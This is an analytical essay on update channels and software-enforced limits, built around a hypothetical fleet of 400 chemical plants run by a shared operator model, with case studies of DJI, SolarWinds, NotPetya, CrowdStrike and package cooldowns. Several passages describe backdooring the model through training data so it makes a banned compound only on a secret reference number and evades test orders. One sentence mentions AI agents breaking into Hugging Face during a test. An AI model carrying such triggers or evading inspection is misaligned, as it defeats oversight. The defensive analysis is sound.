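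### How DJI turned a barrier into a warning

The Therac-25's software failed to enforce a limit that its makers wanted. The Chinese drone maker DJI chose to remove a working limit from its software.

DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013, according to Fortune (2015). The drone finds its position by satellite, and the software compares that position with a map of places such as airports and prisons. DJI added zones over the next few years, some after a drone crashed on the White House lawn. It also released a test version of a new system, GEO. *DJI releases public beta of GEO* (Schroth, 2016) describes the system as "programmatically preventing" drones from entering forbidden zones, with an override for some situations.

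No American law required geofencing in drones. After several near misses at New York's Kennedy airport in 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to make it mandatory in every drone sold in the country, but the bill stalled. One observer told Fortune that the industry's voluntary limits might be meant to hold off harsher legislation.

DJI also decided who could fly in its geofenced areas. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, from a Colorado government site, gives police and fire departments a model letter, to be put on official letterhead, asking the company to unlock their drones. This private company could delay flights that the American authorities had already approved, because pilots who got automated approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within moments might then have to wait while DJI's staff reviewed the same flight by hand.

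In January 2024, DJI began replacing the barriers with warnings in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany. Three more countries followed in June. DJI (2025) announced the same change for the United States from January 13, 2025, with the rest of the EU to follow that month. The no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones". A pilot who flies toward an airport now sees an alert in the app, but can dismiss it and keep flying. To install the change, pilots connected the app to the internet and clicked "Update".

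In a second statement, DJI defended the decision. It said that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had never made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. They had preferred training, fast electronic approvals and Remote ID, a broadcast signal that works like a licence plate. DJI also said that its zones followed an international template for airports that did not always match the FAA's maps, which confused pilots, and that waiting for an unlocking licence could delay rescue work. After a year of the new system in Europe, it reported "no evidence of increased risk". It denied that the change was connected to its political troubles in Washington.

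DJI's former head of policy, Brendan Schulman, publicly disagreed, citing "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). He worried most about pilots who know little about airspace rules. Others doubted that Remote ID could fill the gap. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* cites technical limits and probably low compliance among older drones. The pilots' association AOPA wrote that Remote ID lets the authorities investigate violations "theoretically, at least". Pilots can also switch Remote ID off on drones under 250 grams, which the old geofencing had covered.

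This argument became more heated because a small DJI drone had just hit an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles and damaged its wing. The drone may not have been sending an identification signal, so the FBI had to look for the pilot by other means. But the collision happened before the American change took effect, so it is better evidence that a pilot can be hard to trace than that the warnings made flying more dangerous.

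Neither DJI nor Schulman gave figures with these statements. The effect of removing the barrier depends largely on whom it had been stopping. A drone that won't take off protects a hobbyist who doesn't know an airport is nearby better than a message on a screen does, but it only delays a fire crew with permission to fly. DJI gave up some protection against careless pilots to remove a burden on legitimate ones. This may have been a reasonable trade, but the company made it alone, and the people on the ground and in aircraft whom it affected had no say.

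DJI also insisted that GEO had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool", which is hard to reconcile with requiring pilots to apply for a licence to fly. Regulators and the public may well have relied on the barrier for years, while DJI regarded it as a feature it could withdraw. The developer of an operator model could take the same view of the model's refusal to make a compound. It could announce an update removing the refusal, break no law and cite complaints from plant owners that the limit was blocking legitimate orders.

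### What it costs to remove a limit

Removing a hardware limit everywhere costs roughly the number of sites times the cost per site. Suppose legislators had every one of the 400 plants bolt a steel plate across the pipe that delivers an ingredient of the banned compound. Taking a plate out means stopping the line, draining it, unbolting the plate and testing the pipe. If that costs $50,000 at each site, including lost production, the total is $20 million. Ten crews that each finish one site a week would need 40 weeks. (All the amounts here are invented.)

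If the limit is in the shared model instead, the developer pays for one release to remove it. If retraining and testing cost $500,000, that is $1,250 for each of the 400 plants, and the new version could reach them all in a day or two. With these figures, a hardware limit costs more to remove than one in the model once there are more than ten sites. For 4,000 plants, removing the hardware limit would cost $200 million, while the model update would still cost $500,000. If the limit is a sentence in the model's instructions, removing it costs almost nothing.

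Hardware removals are also harder to hide. Each one leaves an open pipe and a work order, and several people know who did the work. If an inspector has just a 1 percent chance of learning of each removal, and these chances are independent, the probability that all 400 stay secret is 0.99^400, or about 2 percent. A software release leaves a new version number at every plant, but the number doesn't show what changed, and only a small group at the developer knows. Their secret could come out too, perhaps when a plant accepts an order it used to refuse, but by then every plant in the fleet may be able to make the compound.

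A single owner who wants to escape the limit can find a steel plate easier to remove than a limit in the model. One plant manager could have the plate removed for $50,000 and recover the money with a few good orders. The same manager cannot retrain the developer's model, and if nobody on site can still run a batch by hand, the only way out may be to switch suppliers. Steel is therefore the better protection against a developer, or someone who has taken over its update channel, lifting the limit for everyone at once, though a shared model may be better protection against owners who cheat one at a time. Which danger matters more depends on the product. One cheating plant adds little to the groundwater pollution from a compound that takes decades to accumulate, but one plant making a nerve agent would be enough to cause serious harm.

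Hardware is also less selective than a model. The steel plate blocks every product that uses the ingredient, including harmless ones, whereas a model could refuse the one harmful compound and make the rest. But the plate works however an order is worded, while a customer might get around a model's refusal by ordering two intermediate products and combining them elsewhere.

### Adding a missing limit

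Being easy to update also helps when software lacks a limit it should have. In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States that were running a test version of its driver-assistance software. Tesla had programmed the cars to roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour if they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The federal road-safety regulator objected that failing to stop can raise the risk of a crash. Tesla switched the function off with an over-the-air update, so no owner had to visit a workshop. The company knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused.

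A recall that requires a workshop visit takes much longer than a software update, and some owners never bring their cars in. Hardware changes at the plants would also be slow, and some would never be made. If chemists discovered that two common recipes leave an explosive residue in the reactor when run one after the other, the developer could forbid that sequence at every plant overnight. Crews would need most of a year to fit a hardware safeguard. It would be sensible to do both, because the update would protect the plants until the hardware was in place, and the hardware would still protect them if a later update dropped the rule by mistake.

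Tesla and DJI used much the same technology, and the law explains much of the difference between the two cases. American carmakers have to report safety defects to the regulator and repair them, so a public file records what Tesla changed and why. No rule required DJI's barrier, so DJI could remove it without a regulator's approval.

### What governments advise for plants

Official advice on AI in plants has so far addressed accidents more than deliberate restraints. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise against leaving safety decisions to language models, partly because the models can invent plausible but false answers. They also say that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that industrial sites require, and that existing technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing. If plants follow this advice, their shutdown limits will stay in the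 safety instrumented system, where a model update cannot change them.

The advice calls for stricter human oversight the more an AI system can do. A system that only recommends maintenance can feed its suggestions into the plant's usual process for approving changes. Where AI rewrites the control logic itself, CISA and its partners want a person to be required to step in at certain points, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. They also want plants to log the AI's decisions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from an operator's. In the 400 plants, such a log would at least show when the model had stopped issuing the set points for the compound, but not why. The agencies concede that tools for explaining a model's decisions may not be good enough for industrial use.

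The agencies recommend that every process using AI have a way back to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. They advise plants to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch, to plan for bypassing or replacing the AI system, and to test new systems away from live production first.

The agencies recommend that plant owners have contracts requiring vendors to disclose where AI sits in a product, where the model runs and who supplied it. A vendor that discovers its AI may give improper advice or take inappropriate action should tell its customers. Owners should ask whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, and keep control over when to disable AI features. The agencies also remind owners that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government, even against the customer's interests. These recommendations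 are voluntary, and a small plant buying from a dominant supplier may not have the bargaining power to get such terms.

An owner who can turn the model off and return to ordinary control is much better protected against a bad update, such as one that makes the model erratic. But the owner can use the same fallback when an update makes the model refuse a profitable order, by loading the old recipe and making the compound. By the definition used here, a limit that an owner can switch off in this way is not a restraint. To make it one, legislators would have to restrict the fallback for that product or require a second limit in the equipment. Restricting the fallback would leave the plant more exposed to the supplier's mistakes.

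## SolarWinds and the capture of a trusted build process

A supplier can also lose control of its own update channel. In the spring of 2020, the Texas software company SolarWinds sent its customers a series of updates containing a *backdoor*, a hidden way into a computer that bypasses the normal login. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had put it there. SolarWinds signed the updates without knowing about the backdoor, and nobody discovered it for almost nine months.

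The updates were for Orion, a program that many companies and US government agencies used to monitor and manage the devices on their networks. Ullrich (2020), in *SolarWinds Breach Used to Infiltrate Customer Networks (Solarigate)*, explained that an attacker could use it to switch security tools on or off, change settings, install unauthorized patches and block real ones. Orion's position in an office network was much like the operator model's position in the 400 plants, because each sends commands that other equipment carries out.

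### From the break-in to the discovery

The intruders had been inside SolarWinds for more than a year before the first of these updates went out. The company initially traced the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, but about five months after the discovery it reported evidence that the intruders had been using stolen credentials since roughly January 2019. It still did not know how they had got in. It thought the most likely explanations were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or someone tricking an employee.

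Their next step depended on how a company makes a program. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and keep it in a repository that records every change. A build server then *compiles* the source code, or translates it into the program that customers run, which people can read only with great effort. Finally, the company signs the program and puts it on a download server. SolarWinds' programmers could review the source code and its customers could check the signature, but apparently nobody checked that the program matched the source code.

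The intruders targeted SolarWinds' build server. In October 2019 they successfully tested their method by slipping harmless code into an Orion release, and nobody noticed. On February 20, 2020, they began inserting the backdoor. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that SolarWinds hired, describes the tool they used. The tool detected Orion builds, replaced one source file with an altered copy before the build server read it, and then restored the original. The intruders took care not to cause build errors, which would have made the programmers look more closely. The repository never changed, so a programmer reviewing it would have found only SolarWinds' own code.

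SolarWinds then signed the result. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, the report that made the backdoor public, dates the signature on one altered file to March 24, 2020. The signature was genuine, but a valid signature does not show that a build is clean, and intruders had taken over the server that produced this one. Ullrich first listed the signer's mark among the signs of infection, but a reader then found the same mark on a copy of Orion that otherwise looked clean. The mark identified the company, so it appeared on both clean and altered files.

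Customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity*, a report by the US Congress's audit office. The updates came from SolarWinds' own website, like any others. Once installed, the backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks, so a customer who tested the update on a spare computer for a few days would have seen nothing unusual. The backdoor then collected information about the system and contacted the intruders' servers, disguising the messages as Orion's ordinary traffic. The intruders used this information to decide, customer by customer, whether to go further.

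In June 2020 the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' build system. After that, even a perfect inspection of new builds would have found nothing wrong, but customers were still running the old, compromised ones.

FireEye, one of the victims, found the first evidence in November while investigating its own break-in. Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) reports that SolarWinds learned of the backdoor on December 12. Two days later, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected copies of Orion. The American and British governments publicly blamed the SVR in April 2021.

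### Why 18,000 customers became fewer than 100

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version of SolarWinds' software, and the company first reported that they might be vulnerable. Many news reports treated that figure as the number of victims, but SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers, or at most about 1 in 180.

Part of the gap comes from customers who downloaded the update but never installed it, or who installed it on a server with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact anyone. For the remaining servers, SolarWinds analysed a sample of DNS data, the records of computers looking up internet addresses. It concluded that only a very small proportion had communicated with the server the intruders used to issue commands.

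SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, so the government's counts are a useful check. CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), issued in January with the FBI and two intelligence bodies, also gives a figure of about 18,000 affected customers. It reports that the intruders had gone further at "a much smaller number", including fewer than ten federal agencies. Six weeks later, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), the security official Anne Neuberger counted nine agencies and about 100 companies.

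Neuberger's total is slightly higher than the company's, possibly because the same intruders also used other routes. MITRE ATT&CK's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists password guessing, deceptive emails and access through other suppliers. Some of the companies she counted may therefore never have installed the update. GAO later repeated SolarWinds' estimate of fewer than 100, so its figure is not independent confirmation. Neuberger expected that more victims might turn up, and GAO warned that the intruders could still have hidden access to some networks. About a hundred is probably the right order of magnitude for the victims that investigators could find.

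The intruders could have entered far more networks than they did. They were after intelligence, and GAO describes the victims as customers of high intelligence value. FireEye found that the backdoor sent out each customer's network name in encoded form, which let the intruders pick their targets. They could also permanently shut down the backdoor wherever they had no use for it. They had probably taken files from SolarWinds too, and one of these may have held customers' names and the internet addresses those customers used to download software, which would have made it easier to choose targets.

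The intruders' restraint very likely delayed their discovery. If each customer they entered had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of raising the alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 10 percent with 100 victims. With 18,000 victims, about 18 would be expected to raise the alarm, and the chance that none did would be practically zero. The real odds were worse for the intruders than in this example, because organizations worth spying on tend to have good security staff. One of the victims, a company that specializes in finding intruders, discovered them.

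Neuberger pointed out that many of the hacked companies sold technology themselves, and that intruders could use their products to launch further intrusions. An intruder who wanted to reach the 400 plants might therefore start with a cloud company that hosts the model developer's servers, or a small firm whose software the developer's engineers use every day, instead of the developer itself.

Selective use would suit someone who wanted to get around a restraint. An intruder in the fleet's channel could send all 400 plants a version of the model that refuses to make the banned compound unless the order contains a certain reference number. The intruder could then place such an order at one plant. An inspector who sent test orders without the number would get a refusal from every plant, including the one making the compound. A limit that legislators built into the shared model could fail this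 way for years and still pass every test.

### The same access used for destruction

GAO notes that the SolarWinds intruders could have carried out "far more destructive operations" with the access they had. Neuberger also worried that such broad access could become disruptive. Three years earlier, attackers had used another update channel to do this kind of damage.

M.E.Doc is a Ukrainian accounting program that a large share of the country's businesses used to file their taxes. In the spring of 2017, hackers broke into its developer's systems and added a backdoor to several updates. The backdoor collected each victim company's official registration number, so the hackers could have picked out a few companies to spy on. Instead, on June 27, the day before a national holiday, they used it to send out NotPetya, a program that scrambled a computer's files and displayed a ransom demand. Victims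 who paid could not get their data back, because the attackers had no working way to restore it.

NotPetya then spread by itself inside each network, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows, so it also hit computers that had never run M.E.Doc. Foreign companies with a Ukrainian office were among the worst affected. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, according to its chairman. The American drug maker Merck lost production and had to borrow vaccine doses from a US government stockpile. At Chernobyl, staff went back to measuring radiation by hand. American officials later put the worldwide damage at around $10 billion, and in February 2018 the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

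The attackers in the two cases started from nearly the same position, with a backdoor in a product that their targets trusted and updated. The SVR was able to read its victims' files for months because few people had any reason to look. NotPetya's attackers revealed themselves within hours and lost their access. An intruder who controls an update channel can use it quietly and selectively for a long time or launch one large attack, and can switch from the first to the second at any time. A developer who discovers a backdoor that has only been used for spying therefore can't conclude that the intruder planned only to spy.

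A NotPetya-style attack on the fleet would be a release designed to push the pressure too high at every plant on the same night. Even if the safety systems shut down every reactor in time, 400 plants would be down at once, with ruined batches in their vessels and a control model that nobody could trust. Customers could not turn to another producer, as they would if one plant failed, so the shutdowns alone would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to cause a shortage.

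### Attacks on other parts of the path

Few attackers have the patience and skill that the SVR's method required. But SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, warned that similar build processes probably existed at other companies worldwide, according to Krebs on Security (2021). Although the warning was convenient for a company under heavy criticism, attackers have since captured several other update channels, often with much less effort.

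The closest match to SolarWinds is a campaign of May 2026 called Mini Shai-Hulud. It targeted popular open-source tools for programmers, whose makers use an automated *pipeline* to build, sign and publish each new version. According to a consultancy's summary on Mondaq, attackers hijacked these pipelines and published malicious updates with valid signatures. The updates stole passwords and access keys from the programmers who installed them, including keys to other release pipelines, which the attackers used to spread further. The affected packages included some from Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, and Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking models' output. These packages contained ordinary code, not model weights, but an attack on the weights might begin with stealing keys from people who build AI products.

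In 2025, attackers tampered with a handful of widely used packages on a public registry where programmers share reusable code. Routine updates then spread the tampered code to up to 25,000 projects, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The commentary compares this to swapping the bolts in a trusted supplier's warehouse for defective ones, which then end up in every product built with them.

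Attackers can also tamper with the delivery of an update instead of its build. On January 20, 2026, intruders used a regional update server for eScan, an Indian antivirus program, to distribute a malicious file for about two hours. The Hacker News reports that the file carried a fake, invalid signature. A strict signature check would have rejected it, so eScan's updater evidently didn't run one or didn't act on the result. The security company Kaspersky saw attempted infections on hundreds of machines, mostly in South Asia and the Philippines.

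The file also blocked further updates from eScan while making the program look recently updated. The company took the affected servers offline for more than eight hours and prepared a repair, but could not deliver it automatically to the machines that needed it, so customers had to contact the company to get it. A developer who plans to fix a bad release by sending another one is assuming that the bad release won't disable the update channel.

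AOMEI Backupper, a backup program for Windows, had an even weaker spot in its update process. The program regularly checks AOMEI's servers for updates. A small text file on the server names the package to download and gives a checksum, a number computed from the package that shows whether it arrived unaltered. The text file was unsigned, so anyone who could edit it could name a different package and supply the matching checksum.

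According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026), attackers tampered with the servers at least three times, for ten minutes on May 28, six on July 16 and five on July 20. Researchers at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant, who disclosed the campaign in October together with another security company, think the attackers did this more than three times. The researchers found affected organizations in 11 countries.

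These short windows made the attackers as hard to catch as the SVR, though they could not pick their victims as the SVR had. If every copy of a program checks for updates once a day at a random time, a ten-minute window reaches about 1 in 144 of them. In a fleet of 400 plants, that would be two or three. Anyone who downloaded the update an hour later to inspect it would get the genuine file. As with SolarWinds, repairing the servers did not remove the backdoor from machines that already had it.

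The attackers also put a genuine, signed copy of a commercial remote-control program on AOMEI customers' computers, where it loaded a malicious file placed next to it. The Mondaq summary describes a similar trick with HWMonitor, a Windows utility. In both cases the signed program was authentic, but its signature did not cover the other files it loaded. An operator model also loads other files, so the plant could run the developer's genuine, validly signed weights under instructions that an intruder had rewritten.

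The places where companies get their models are also targets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a main distribution point for models.

### What carries over to model updates

Like an Orion update, a new version of an operator model would come from a trusted supplier and reach every customer, and an intruder could make it misbehave at only a few plants. The attacks described above also have fairly direct counterparts in attacks on operator models.

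| Case | Point captured | Would a signature check at the plant help? | Counterpart in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Build server | No, the supplier signed the result | Someone adds examples to the training data after the research leads have approved it |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | Automated release pipeline | No, the signatures were valid | The release system signs and publishes a version that no manager approved |
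| eScan | Regional update server | Yes, if the plant refuses files that fail it | Plants in one region receive a different set of weights |
| AOMEI | Unsigned file that names the download | Only if the signature covers every file | Genuine weights arrive with altered instructions or settings |

Training a model takes the place of compiling a program, and this makes tampering much harder to trace. Investigators at SolarWinds had the original source code, and once they suspected the build, they could take the finished program apart and find the added code. A model's nearest equivalent to source code is its training data and training procedure, and nobody can translate the weights back into either. Fine-tuning usually shifts many weights slightly, so comparing an old version with a new one will show that they differ, as they should, but not that someone has taught the new one to respond to a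 particular reference number.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, which is possible because the same source code should produce the same program each time. This check is less conclusive for AI training. Two untampered runs on the same data can end with slightly different weights, because many chips work in parallel and small rounding differences build up. Training a large model a second time to check the first would also be very expensive, although repeating a small fine-tuning run might be affordable.

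AI developers have one advantage over software companies. Compiling is supposed to turn one file into a completely different one, so the SolarWinds intruders could hide their change in that step. Once a model is trained, its weights can stay exactly the same from the last safety test to the plant. If someone swaps them in between, comparing the delivered file with the tested one will reveal it. Compressing the weights after testing removes this advantage. An intruder who wants to avoid that comparison has to get in earlier, during training.

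Tampering with a model's training is also less reliable than putting a backdoor in code. Code does what its author wrote, so the SVR could rehearse in October what it planned to do in February. A model that has learned to make the compound for one reference number might also make it for similar numbers, or ignore the right one, and the developer's tests could pick up the odd behaviour. This would probably deter an attacker who needs the change to work at one plant on a particular day, but rough reliability may be enough for one who just wants to cause trouble at many plants.

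Staying off the internet would protect a plant less than it protected Orion's customers. The backdoor in Orion needed commands from outside, so it was useless on a server without internet access. A hidden behaviour in a model needs no connection to the intruder, because its trigger can arrive in an ordinary purchase order over the plant's business network. The behaviour would also leave no trail of address lookups like the one SolarWinds used to estimate the number of victims. Investigators would have to search production records or test the groundwater to find out which of the 400 plants had made the compound.

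Recovery would also be harder. SolarWinds could identify the affected versions and give its customers clean ones. The developer of an operator model could tell the plants to go back to an older version, but it would have to know which versions were clean. If the intruder had altered data used in several rounds of training, every version trained since the alteration might be affected. Outside specialists worked for months before SolarWinds could move its date for the break-in back from September 2019 to January 2019, even though they had readable code to work with.

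## How fast an update spreads, and what a plant gains by waiting or refusing

A supplier's mistake in an update can do serious damage without any intruder. How many plants a faulty update harms depends mainly on how quickly they install it and how long the fault takes to show. A plant that installs later has a better chance of avoiding the fault, but it also goes longer without whatever the update repairs.

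### Two faulty updates sent in good faith

On July 19, 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of its customers' computers with an update to Falcon, a product that runs a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two update routes. New versions of the sensor go first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Patterns for recognizing new kinds of attack are sent separately, in small content files. CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages, and customers received them even if they had chosen an older version of the sensor.

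The company had reasons for this. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) explains that it changed the content files several times a day in response to newly discovered attack techniques. Customers who get such a file a day late spend that day without the protection. The company also regarded the files as configuration data, not code. An automatic validator checked each file before release, and four earlier entries of the same type had worked without trouble.

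CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a small fault in a sensor version from February 2024. That version introduced a new type of content whose definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because all the tests and early files accepted any value for the last input, so the sensor never tried to read it. One of the entries sent out on July 19 required a particular value for that input. The sensor tried to read a 21st input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. The validator had passed the file because it was also written for 21 inputs.

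The faulty CrowdStrike file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines but an average of about 109,000 a minute. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the usual number of sensors were back online. CrowdStrike now sends content files to successively larger groups, observing each group before moving to the next, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

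The other case is an October 2025 over-the-air update to the Jeep Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid, that could cut the drive power on the road. The manufacturer, Chrysler, described the defect to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). After the update, communication could be incomplete between the telematics module, which links the car to outside networks, and the computer that controls the hybrid drive. That computer might then restart, and if it did so while the car was moving, the driver could lose power without warning.

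Chrysler's earliest known reports arrived on October 10, and it opened an investigation on October 14. The regulator called that day to say it had more than 200 complaints and had seen owners discussing the problem online. Chrysler knew of no accidents or injuries. It recalled 24,238 vehicles in the United States and estimated that all of them had the defect. As a stopgap, it updated what it called the "backend policy", presumably a setting on its own servers. The permanent remedy was still under development on October 22, according to NHTSA's *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025).

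CrowdStrike withdrew its file in little more than an hour, whereas Chrysler took four days from the first reports to begin investigating. This is probably largely because the CrowdStrike fault was more visible. Millions of computers crashed at once, while a Jeep that lost power might at first have looked like one broken car. A faulty update at a plant would probably be hard to spot too, since reactors perform badly for many reasons. The Jeep case also shows that an update to a seemingly harmless part can be dangerous. The Jeeps lost power because of an update to the telematics module, which does not drive the car. Similarly, a fault in the software that connects an operator model to a plant's control system could stop production, even though that software does not choose any set points.

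### How many plants a bad release reaches

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a share *r* of the fleet installs the update each hour, and it takes *T* hours from the start of the release until someone finds the fault and halts it. The share of the fleet hit is then

share hit = min(1, *r* × *T*)

where the minimum is there only because the share cannot exceed the whole fleet.

If the developer in the running example releases a new version to all 400 plants over two hours, *r* is one half. If the fault takes six hours to find, *r* × *T* is 3, so every plant gets the bad version, and the last plant has been running it for four hours by the time anyone halts the release. Spreading the release evenly over 24 hours would limit the bad version to a quarter of the fleet, or 100 plants. A staged rollout that sends the version to 1 percent of the fleet and holds it there for 24 hours would limit it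 to four plants, because the fault would appear during the hold.

Even a slow release without stages would have helped CrowdStrike a lot. If it had spread the same deliveries evenly over a day and noticed the crashes just as quickly, about 460,000 machines would have received the file instead of 8.5 million. Chrysler would have needed a much slower release, because any schedule that finished within four days would have reached every car before the investigation began.

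*T* is fixed in these figures, but a fault usually takes longer to find when fewer machines run the update. Suppose a bad version gives each plant a 1 in 100 chance per hour of visible trouble. With all 400 plants running it, the first trouble appears after about 15 minutes on average. With four plants it takes about a day, and the chance of seeing no trouble during a 24-hour hold is 0.99^96, or 38 percent. A first stage of 40 plants would almost never miss such a fault in that time, but would expose ten times as many plants to it. Most developers would want a first stage between these two sizes, or a longer hold.

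It also matters which plants get the update first. If only one plant in fifty makes the compound in a given week, there is a 92 percent chance that none of four plants chosen at random is making it, and a fault in that recipe would then pass the first stage unseen. The same would happen if a batch takes three days and the hold lasts one. A developer could catch more faults with the same four plants by choosing ones that make different products and starting the hold only after each has finished a full batch.

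Even a well-designed rollout fails against a change that stays dormant longer than the holds, because *T* in the formula includes the time before the fault first shows. If the developer updates 1 percent of the fleet, then 10, then 50, then everyone, with a day between steps, the whole fleet has the new version after three days. The SolarWinds backdoor waited up to two weeks before doing anything. A change that waited two weeks would reach all 400 plants eleven days before it did anything. The developer could lengthen the holds to three weeks, but a saboteur who knows the schedule could make the change wait four. If the change is triggered by an event, such as an order with a certain reference number, a hold of any length will miss it unless the event happens at one of the first plants.

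An accidental fault can also go untriggered for months. CrowdStrike sent the February sensor, with its missing input, through the full staged process for program code. The fault stayed on customers' machines for 142 days before a content file triggered it.

A staged rollout also gives plant owners little protection against a change the developer intends. If the first four plants refuse to make the compound, the developer will conclude that the release is working and continue. At best, one of the four will warn the other owners during the hold, which helps only those who can delay the update.

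### The cost of waiting

A plant that controls when it installs updates can hold each one back for a fixed number of days so that others can find its faults first. But updates often fix security flaws, and attackers can study a published fix to learn what the flaw was. Each day of waiting therefore lowers the risk of installing a faulty update but raises the risk of an attack through a flaw the update would have fixed.

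To see how the two balance, let *B* be the expected loss if the plant installs at once, meaning the chance that the release is bad times the damage it would do. Suppose half of the remaining bad releases come to light, and are withdrawn, every *h* days. Let *A* be the expected loss per day from leaving the old flaw open. For a delay of *d* days, the expected loss is

*L*(*d*) = *B* × 2^(−*d*/*h*) + *A* × *d*

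The first term shrinks as the plant waits, and the second grows. The best delay is *h* × log₂(0.69*B* / (*hA*)) days, when one more day would add as much risk from the flaw as it removes from bad releases. If that number is negative, the plant should install at once.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 release in 200 is bad and would cost a plant $10 million, so *B* is $50,000. Half the undiscovered bad releases come to light each day, so *h* is 1. An attack through the flaw would also cost $10 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening on any given day, so *A* is $1,000. The best delay is then about five days, which cuts the expected loss from $50,000 to about $6,600. The table also shows the results if attacks are 10 or 50 times as likely.

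| Days waited | Ordinary flaw ($1,000 a day) | Attacks 10 times as likely ($10,000 a day) | Attacks 50 times as likely ($50,000 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $14,500 | $32,500 | $112,500 |
| 5 | $6,600 | $51,600 | $251,600 |
| 7 | $7,400 | $70,400 | $350,400 |
| 30 | $30,000 | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |

In the middle column, the best delay is a little under two days. In the last column, any delay makes things worse. A single rule for all updates would therefore work badly, because waiting a week is nearly ideal when the update fixes an ordinary flaw but a bad mistake when attackers are already using the flaw.

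A real plant would have trouble estimating *A* and *B*, and the formula leaves out the cost of stopping production to install an update. It is therefore more useful for showing whether the best delay gets longer or shorter as conditions change than for choosing its exact length.

### Cooldowns in software packages

Programmers have recently been running something close to this experiment. Most software includes many packages of shared code, and automatic tools often pull in new versions of them within minutes. A *cooldown* makes the tool ignore a version until it has been public for a set time. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, added an optional cooldown to its updating tool, Dependabot, in July 2025. It made a three-day wait the default in July 2026, according to its *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

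The case for waiting rests on how quickly people find malicious versions. In September 2025, an attacker tricked one programmer into giving up a password and published altered versions of *chalk*, *debug* and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. These versions were live for about two hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* draws on a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that a waiting period, or cooldown, could have filtered out most of the short-lived ones. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that William Woodruff, who helped to popularize the idea, looked at ten prominent attacks and found that in eight of them the attackers had less than a week before someone caught them.

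That record only partly matches the worked example. People catch many bad packages within hours, faster than in the example. But two of Woodruff's ten attacks lasted a week or more, while fewer than 1 percent of bad releases in the example last that long. If a fifth of them do, a plant that waits seven days has an expected loss of about $17,000 instead of $7,400. Waiting is still much better than installing at once, although most of the benefit probably comes in the first few days. The real share of long-lived attacks may be higher, because undiscovered attacks can't be counted. GitHub warns that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors or a compromised build system, so a cooldown would have done little to stop the SolarWinds updates.

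There is less evidence on what cooldowns achieve in practice. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot between July 2025 and April 2026, when the cooldown was still optional. Only 135, about 9 percent, adopted it. Seven days was by far the most common setting, and few projects set different delays for large and small updates, although the tool allowed it. Many adopters were responding to a warning from an automatic checker. The study did not measure whether adopters suffered fewer attacks.

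Nesbitt lists delays in different tools ranging from two hours for extensions to a popular code editor to 21 days for one security company's automatic upgrades. He also found that, for one type of package, Dependabot counted the delay from the date when the programmer had marked the code as a version, which could be months before its release. A version marked 100 days ago and released yesterday would pass a seven-day cooldown immediately. A plant would have to count its delay from the day the developer makes a new model available, not from the end of training.

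Dependabot exempts security repairs from the cooldown and proposes them immediately. This is consistent with the formula, since such repairs tend to have a high *A*. But a reader commenting on *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) objected that if a package's maintainer can trigger an instant upgrade, a malicious maintainer can bypass the wait. Someone other than the supplier would therefore have to confirm that a plant's update was urgent.

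### Less time between a repair and an attack

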